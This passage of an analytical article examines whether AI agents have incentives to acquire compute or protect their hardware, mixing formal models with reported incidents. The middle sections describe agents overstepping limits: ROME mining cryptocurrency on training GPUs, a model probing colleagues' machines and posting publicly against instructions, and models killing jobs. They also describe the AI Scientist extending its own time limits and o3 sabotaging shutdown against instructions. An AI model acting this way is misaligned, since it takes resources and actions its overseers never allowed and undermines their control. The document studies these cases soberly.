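The equation needs no separate limit on thinking time, because the environment determines how much computation the program gets. Orseau and Ring point out that the agent can improve the physical device that runs it, and that AIXI and the Gödel machine, as currently defined, can't predict or control this effect.

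The worked example shows how upgrading to a faster processor can score higher under the equation. Suppose the environment gives the agent 20 decisions, weights them equally and never breaks its machine. A program that keeps its present processor gets 1,339.5 points. A program that first gives up 60 points to double its speed gets 1,540.4, about 201 more. Under the standard formula, both programs would make perfect decisions without delay, so the upgrade would only lose 60 points.

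Under the equation, the best program can also be one that protects itself. Orseau and Ring imagine an agent made of cells in a grid, where simple rules determine how each cell changes. Its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so the best program is the one expected to avoid them longest. The program doesn't have to contain the utility function or any representation of the heart.

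Someone outside the environment still has to choose the best program. The $\arg\max$ compares every program of the permitted length, with no limit on computation. Orseau and Ring say that genuine choice belongs to the programmers who write the initial program, although the programmers are also part of the environment. Orseau and Ring also concede that "we greatly lack insight into" $\rho$, which describes how the universe behaves. Their framework therefore defines the best program but gives no practical way to find it.

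A program that reasons about its own future versions faces another difficulty. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) introduces a study by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of self-improving agents that treat those versions as an ordinary part of the environment. In one model based on formal logic, a naive agent can put off an important task forever, because each version can justify waiting on the grounds that a later one will do the task. An agent that always upgrades before it starts work could postpone the work forever in the same way.

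### A world that is always bigger

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (December 2025), the agent has limited capacity because it is a finite machine inside an infinite environment. Researchers often impose such limits by hand instead, such as by restricting what an agent can store.

The paper gives the agent an unusual goal called *interactivity*, which is the complexity of the agent's future behavior minus the complexity that remains once its past behavior is known. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Interactivity is high when future behavior is complex but past behavior helps to predict it. The paper proves that the agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and that the agent can always use additional capacity to increase it.

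In tests of a simplified form of this goal, neural networks observed only their own actions. Networks with only linear layers sustained interactivity. Adding layers increased it greatly, while widening them increased it only slightly. Deep networks with a common nonlinear component failed to sustain it, even though they can represent more kinds of behavior, so more capacity helps only if the agent can learn to use it.

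This makes capacity valuable for one particular goal. It doesn't show that capacity helps with most goals, and the paper's agent has no action for acquiring more.

The paper also proves that an embedded agent can be equivalently described as a separate agent exchanging observations and actions with an environment if the environment affects the agent's internal state only through its inputs. A program on a well-protected server comes close to meeting this condition. An anvil hitting the server or a technician replacing the chip would violate it.

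### The models compared

| Model | Reason to stop thinking | Reason to want compute for thinking | Reason to protect the processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula and AIXI | None | None | None |
| AIXI with death | None | None | Against destruction, if rewards are positive |
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | None | None | Only as a tool for acting, unless the modeler adds death |
| Turner and colleagues | None | None | Against shutdown, for most rearrangements of the rewards |
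| Real-time reinforcement learning | None within a time step | For the designer | Only if the environment includes the hardware |
| Priced computations | Yes | If an action can lower the price | If the state includes failures |
| Agent that learns the value of upgrades | Not modeled | If past upgrades helped | If past protection helped |
| Orseau and Ring | Yes, if delay lowers utility | Yes, if it raises utility | Yes, if losing it lowers utility |
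| Agent in a bigger world | Not modeled | More capacity allows more interactivity | Not modeled |

The reason to stop thinking is the easiest to restore, since it only requires a penalty for thinking. The other reasons also require a link between the agent's actions and its hardware.

### Two ways to hide an incentive

Critics of Cartesian models sometimes complain that these models hide an agent's incentives. This can mean that a theorist using such a model won't see the incentives, or that a system designed using one won't have them.

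The proof that speed is worth nothing supports the complaint about theorists. Someone who analyzed the chess robot with the standard formula would conclude that it had no interest in a faster chip. That holds for the robot as the formula models it, but a real robot would value a faster chip because it has to search for its moves.

If a program chooses actions by predicting their consequences, but its model of the world leaves out its own processor, it won't plan to protect the processor and may damage it by accident. Orseau and Ring warn that an agent may behave very riskily if it doesn't recognize that something could alter its computing device or memory.

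A system that learns from rewards can learn to speed up its computing without a model of its processor. Suppose a program always does 23 steps of computation before each decision, at one step a second, and nets 67.0 points. If it first closes an idle process on its computer, this lowers its score by 1 point but doubles its speed, and it nets 77.5. A learning algorithm that only tracks the average reward after each action will come to favor closing the process, even if nothing in the program represents the processor or why the action works.

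The algorithm can learn to close the process only if the program tries closing it during training, closing it affects the hardware, and speed affects the reward. If the training environment pauses while the program thinks, the program's decisions are worth 90.0 points with the process open and 89.0 with it closed, so the algorithm learns to leave it open. Training in an environment that pauses can therefore remove the incentive from the system as well as from the theory, at least until the system continues learning in an environment that doesn't pause.

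The learned habit can be as narrow as the robot vacuum cleaner's return to its charger. If the computer changes, the program may keep closing the same process even though this no longer helps, and ignore a different process that now slows it down.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes experiments in which computing resources accumulate without any agent seeking them. Two programs repeatedly play matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if both show the same side of a coin and the other wins if they don't. Each program predicts its opponent's moves using a table of past play, which grows when the program wins and shrinks when it loses. Over a wide range of settings, one program eventually gets all the resources and the other can never recover. More frequent random moves can prevent this, because no table can predict them. Neither program has a goal concerning its table or any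 action that directly enlarges it. The resources accumulate because the rules of the experiment give the winner more memory, which helps it win again.

Even a planner that places itself outside the world could come to value a faster chip, if it learned about the world from experience on a real computer. The zero-value proof assumes that the agent predicts the same inputs after an upgrade as after doing nothing. But a planner that counts time in its own decisions would see a car that used to move 2 meters between decisions move only 1 after the upgrade. The planner could conclude that ordering a chip slows traffic, so it would have a reason to order one whenever traffic was too fast for it. This explanation would be wrong, and the planner might also mistakenly expect the slower traffic to be safer for pedestrians.

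## What AI systems have done with computing resources

An AI system that takes over a processor may use it for thinking or for other work. It may also have no use for the processor and be acting on a habit from training that happens to involve processors. The reported cases seldom show which explanation is right. They are harder to interpret because an agent built from a language model often thinks on one set of machines and acts on another. The model runs on its developer's servers, while its commands run in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment meant to contain any damage. More processors in the sandbox would speed up the agent's programs but not the model.

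### The ROME incident

The best-known case involves ROME, an open-source language-model agent from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's report, describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning, while ROME was practicing tasks during reinforcement learning. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach the company's internal network, and some like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing huge numbers of calculations.

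The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular times and in several training runs. The researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their own records and saw that the violations coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. They found in the logs that the agent itself had started the steps that led to the violations.

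ROME diverted graphics processors (GPUs) from training to mining, and in another instance opened a connection to an outside computer. No prompt asked for either action, and the tasks didn't require them. The team calls these behaviors "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. This phrase is ambiguous, because instrumental mining would serve some goal of the agent's, while a side effect would not. The team reports no reasoning by the agent about why it mined, and doesn't say that mining raised its reward.

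Press accounts claimed more than the team reported. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* describes an agent that "went rogue and started a side hustle". Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* presents the mining as a way to get a high score and places it outside the training stage. The team reported that the mining happened during training and did not link it to the score. Their account also does not support retellings in which the agent had reasoned that more compute would help it.

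Mining would be an odd way to get compute for thinking, because it uses compute. An agent might accept slower thinking for a while to earn money for a better machine, but *Let It Flow* reports no attempt to spend anything. ROME's thinking also probably ran on different machines from the mining. In the setup the paper describes, a relay passes requests from the agent's sandbox to separate machines that run the model, and the training system decides how many GPUs those machines get.

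Live Science suggests that ROME's training data may have included material about mining, which the agent could have been imitating. It's also possible that ROME ran someone else's mining program without planning to mine. The team drew on about a million public code repositories for its training data, and such repositories sometimes contain malicious files. The team doesn't examine either possibility in its account. After the incident, it built tasks containing security traps, some of them malicious files, and used examples of safe behavior on these tasks for further training.

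### Time limits, missing machines and shared notes

In 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI introduced the AI Scientist, a system that wrote and ran machine-learning experiments. When an experiment exceeded its time limit, the system sometimes edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. The extra computing time was for the experiment, not for the language model's own thinking, although the results could inform what the system did next.

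Extending the time limit is a sensible choice for a system that loses nothing by taking longer. Suppose the agent in the worked example has no penalty for thinking but must stop after 30 seconds. Extending the limit to 60 seconds raises the value of its decision from 95.0 to 99.8. Doubling its speed would have the same effect, but changing one number is easier than writing faster code. When delay lowers the score, doubling the speed is better than doubling the limit. If each second subtracts 1 point and the limit is 10 seconds, the agent nets 53.2. Doubling the limit raises that to 66.5, while doubling the speed raises it to 76.5. A developer who wants faster code should therefore subtract points for the time the system takes.

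More recent cases involve agents that run for hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one incident, after finding that an expected resource had disappeared, the model explored other machines belonging to the same employee and tried unsuccessfully to enter colleagues' machines. In another, its file searches had stalled and every command hung, so it tried to end every process it was allowed to end on that machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI judged both incidents low in severity and saw no good reason for the exploration. The model may have been trying to regain a working computer on which to run its tools, since neither incident involved the servers that ran the model itself.

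The same model also kept trying where earlier models gave up. It spent an hour finding a way to post a result publicly, although OpenAI's researchers had told it to post only on the company's internal chat. If the model lost nothing it valued by spending that hour, then under the theory it had no reason to stop early.

The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, reports that an earlier version of the model took down costly evaluation jobs while handling a researcher's request. Ending other people's jobs can free processors, but Anthropic classes the behavior as recklessness, not as an attempt to gain resources.

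In 2025, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish reported that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. A shutdown takes away the model's compute but also ends its task, so the result doesn't show whether the model was protecting its ability to think or just trying to finish.

In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing reports of misaligned behavior under a new disclosure framework. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six. No agent in these incidents tried to get more compute or run for longer, but in one incident, agents obtained the results of other agents' computation by using an internal software repository as a message board, where they shared progress and asked for help. One agent read that others had found the task impossible,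 and concluded that its own answer would probably be incomplete too. The other agents' notes gave it the benefit of additional thinking, which extra processors can also provide. The agents might equally have been imitating human programmers, who often ask colleagues for help.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) covers four incidents involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI labeled two of its new cases critical, but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened. Disclosure under the framework is also voluntary. So although no agent in these reports seized compute for its own thinking, this is only weak evidence that none has done so.

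### Estimating one's own running time

To calculate what a faster machine is worth, an agent needs some idea of how long its thinking takes, and language models estimate this poorly. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) tested models from four families on 68 tasks. Before starting, the models overestimated how long they would need by a factor of 4 to 7, predicting minutes for tasks they finished in seconds. GPT-5 was right only 18 percent of the time when it compared pairs of tasks whose apparent difficulty was misleading. The models' estimates after finishing were no better, and were off by about a factor of ten in either direction. In longer tasks with many steps, the errors were 5- to 10-fold. Garikaparthi concludes that models have learned facts about durations from text but have no experience of their own speed.

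How much harm this does depends on whether the agent can see a clock. Suppose the agent in the worked example believes each step takes four to seven times as long as it does. If it calculates a stopping time and uses a clock to stop then, it still nets between 60.8 and 66.8 points, close to the best possible 67.0, because it plans too few steps but allows too much time for each, and the two errors largely cancel. If it counts steps instead, it stops much too soon, netting 50.8 points when it is wrong by a factor of four and 26.4 when it is wrong by a factor of seven.

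The same mistake would make the agent overvalue faster hardware. It would expect doubling its speed to add 23 to 25 points per decision, when the true gain for an agent that stops at the right time is 13.0 points. Poor self-knowledge can therefore make an agent value compute more as well as less.

A model could try to measure time by counting the tokens it writes, but this works only while it does nothing else. *Timely Machine* (2026) points out that an agent's total time also includes the time its tools take:

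$$t_{\text{all}} = \sum_i \left( t_{\text{gen}}^{(i)} + t_{\text{tool}}^{(i)} \right)$$

Here $t_{\text{gen}}^{(i)}$ is the time the model spends writing at step $i$, and $t_{\text{tool}}^{(i)}$ is the time it waits for a tool. If an agent writes 2,000 tokens at a hundredth of a second each and then waits five minutes for a program, it has spent 20 of the 320 seconds thinking. Doubling the model's speed would save 10 seconds, or about 3 percent of the total.

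### Keeping to a budget

Developers can partly make up for this ignorance by telling the agent what it has left. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), the agent has one GPU, eight processor cores and 64 gigabytes of memory, and it can look up how much time and how much of its allowance for language model calls remain. The allowance covers both the agent's own thinking and any calls its programs make, so more thinking leaves less for the programs. The run ends when either the time or the allowance runs out.

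*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) gives its agent a progress message after each tenth of the budget and an order to finish when it has used nine tenths. If the agent doesn't finish in time, the system submits its most recent output, which may not be its best. The agent should therefore keep its best answer in its most recent output, or leave enough budget to submit the answer itself.

An agent must know its budget and also predict how much of it the task will need. *BAGEN* (2026) tests this prediction by stopping agents partway through a task and asking whether they can finish within a token limit. An agent that thinks it can must give lower and upper estimates of the tokens it still needs. Otherwise, it should answer "impossible". To answer well, the agent needs something like a performance profile for that task.

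Training helps models keep to a token limit. In experiments on mathematics problems, *BudgetThinker* (2025) found that a model with no such training kept to its limit poorly. Another training method taught the model to respect limits, but the model often stopped with much of its allowance unused. *BudgetThinker* inserts markers into the model's reasoning to show how many tokens remain, and the trained model used nearly all of its allowance without going far over. Using nearly all of the allowance is right only if unused tokens have no value. If delay is harmful, as in the worked example, an agent may do better to stop well before its allowance runs out.

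An agent can also run quick and extended reasoning at the same time, rather than choosing between a quick answer and a good one. Wen and colleagues built a system called AgileThinker that does this while a game continues. As the games became harder and the time shorter, it consistently did better than agents that used only one kind of reasoning. The robot built by Dean and colleagues similarly planned with one module while acting with another. Such an agent depends less on knowing its own speed, because it has a quick answer to fall back on.

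### Training models to think less

Most training gives a language model little reason to be brief, because the environment stays paused while the model reasons. Schneider and colleagues note that this suits coding and most computer use. However, it also means that longer reasoning doesn't lower the model's reward unless the developer adds a penalty for length. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) added one in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, using a reward based on Russell and Wefald's value of computation.

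$$R(x,y,z) = \log \pi(y \mid z, x) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma\, l(z)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the correct answer, $z$ the model's chain of reasoning and $l(z)$ its length in tokens. The function $\pi$ gives the probability that the model produces the correct answer, and $\gamma$ sets the penalty for length. Suppose a chain raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.8, and the penalty for its length is 0.5. The reward is then 0.89. A chain of the same length that raises the probability from 0.8 to 0.9 gets a reward of −0.38.

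The model wrote four chains of reasoning for each question. The researchers kept those that scored above the average of the four, trained the model on them, and repeated the process for five rounds. They compared the result with STaR, which trains on reasoning of any length that led to a correct answer.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
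| Llama 3.2 3B | Priced reasoning | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Priced reasoning | 63.5% | 146 |

The models clearly used fewer tokens, but their gains in accuracy were within the margin of error. They also adapted the length of their reasoning to the question. The smaller model's chains of reasoning were up to 50 percent shorter on questions it could answer without reasoning than on the rest.

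The training doesn't directly compare thinking with not thinking. The term $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ is the same for all four chains, so it doesn't affect which ones score above average. The model learns to prefer the shorter of two equally useful chains, and it can learn to skip reasoning only if some of its samples already skip it.

The trained model also can't calculate the value of computation when it answers a question, because the formula requires the correct answer. It has learned a habit that suits the token penalty its designers chose, much like the program in the worked example that always did 23 steps. If tokens later became ten times as expensive, nothing in this training would make it think less. ROME's developers encouraged brevity without a token penalty. They removed long-winded and self-contradictory reasoning from the training examples after finding that it made the agent less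 efficient and worse at using tools.

### Telling the explanations apart

An agent that seeks compute for its own thinking should seek it more in some conditions than in others. For example, researchers could offer such an agent a machine twice as fast for 60 points, in a game with the same payoffs as the worked example. The agent should buy it with five decisions left but not with four. It should never buy it if the game has no deadline and pauses while the agent thinks. These conditions were not varied in any of the reported cases, so the cases can't show whether the behavior depended on the value of thinking.

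If the agent bought the machine in every condition, habit or imitation would explain this better than the theory. If it bought the machine only when the benefit exceeded the price, it might have calculated the value or learned a rule from similar games. Researchers could test which by changing the price or the penalty for delay to values that weren't in its training. An agent that calculates should adjust at once, whereas one with a learned rule may keep buying at the old threshold.

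Asking the agent why it wants the machine would be less informative. Language models learn from text by people who like fast computers, and from arguments like Omohundro's that AI systems will want them, so a model could give the theory's reasons without acting on them. A better test would disguise the upgrade as an unfamiliar item and let the agent discover from experience that it thinks faster after buying one.
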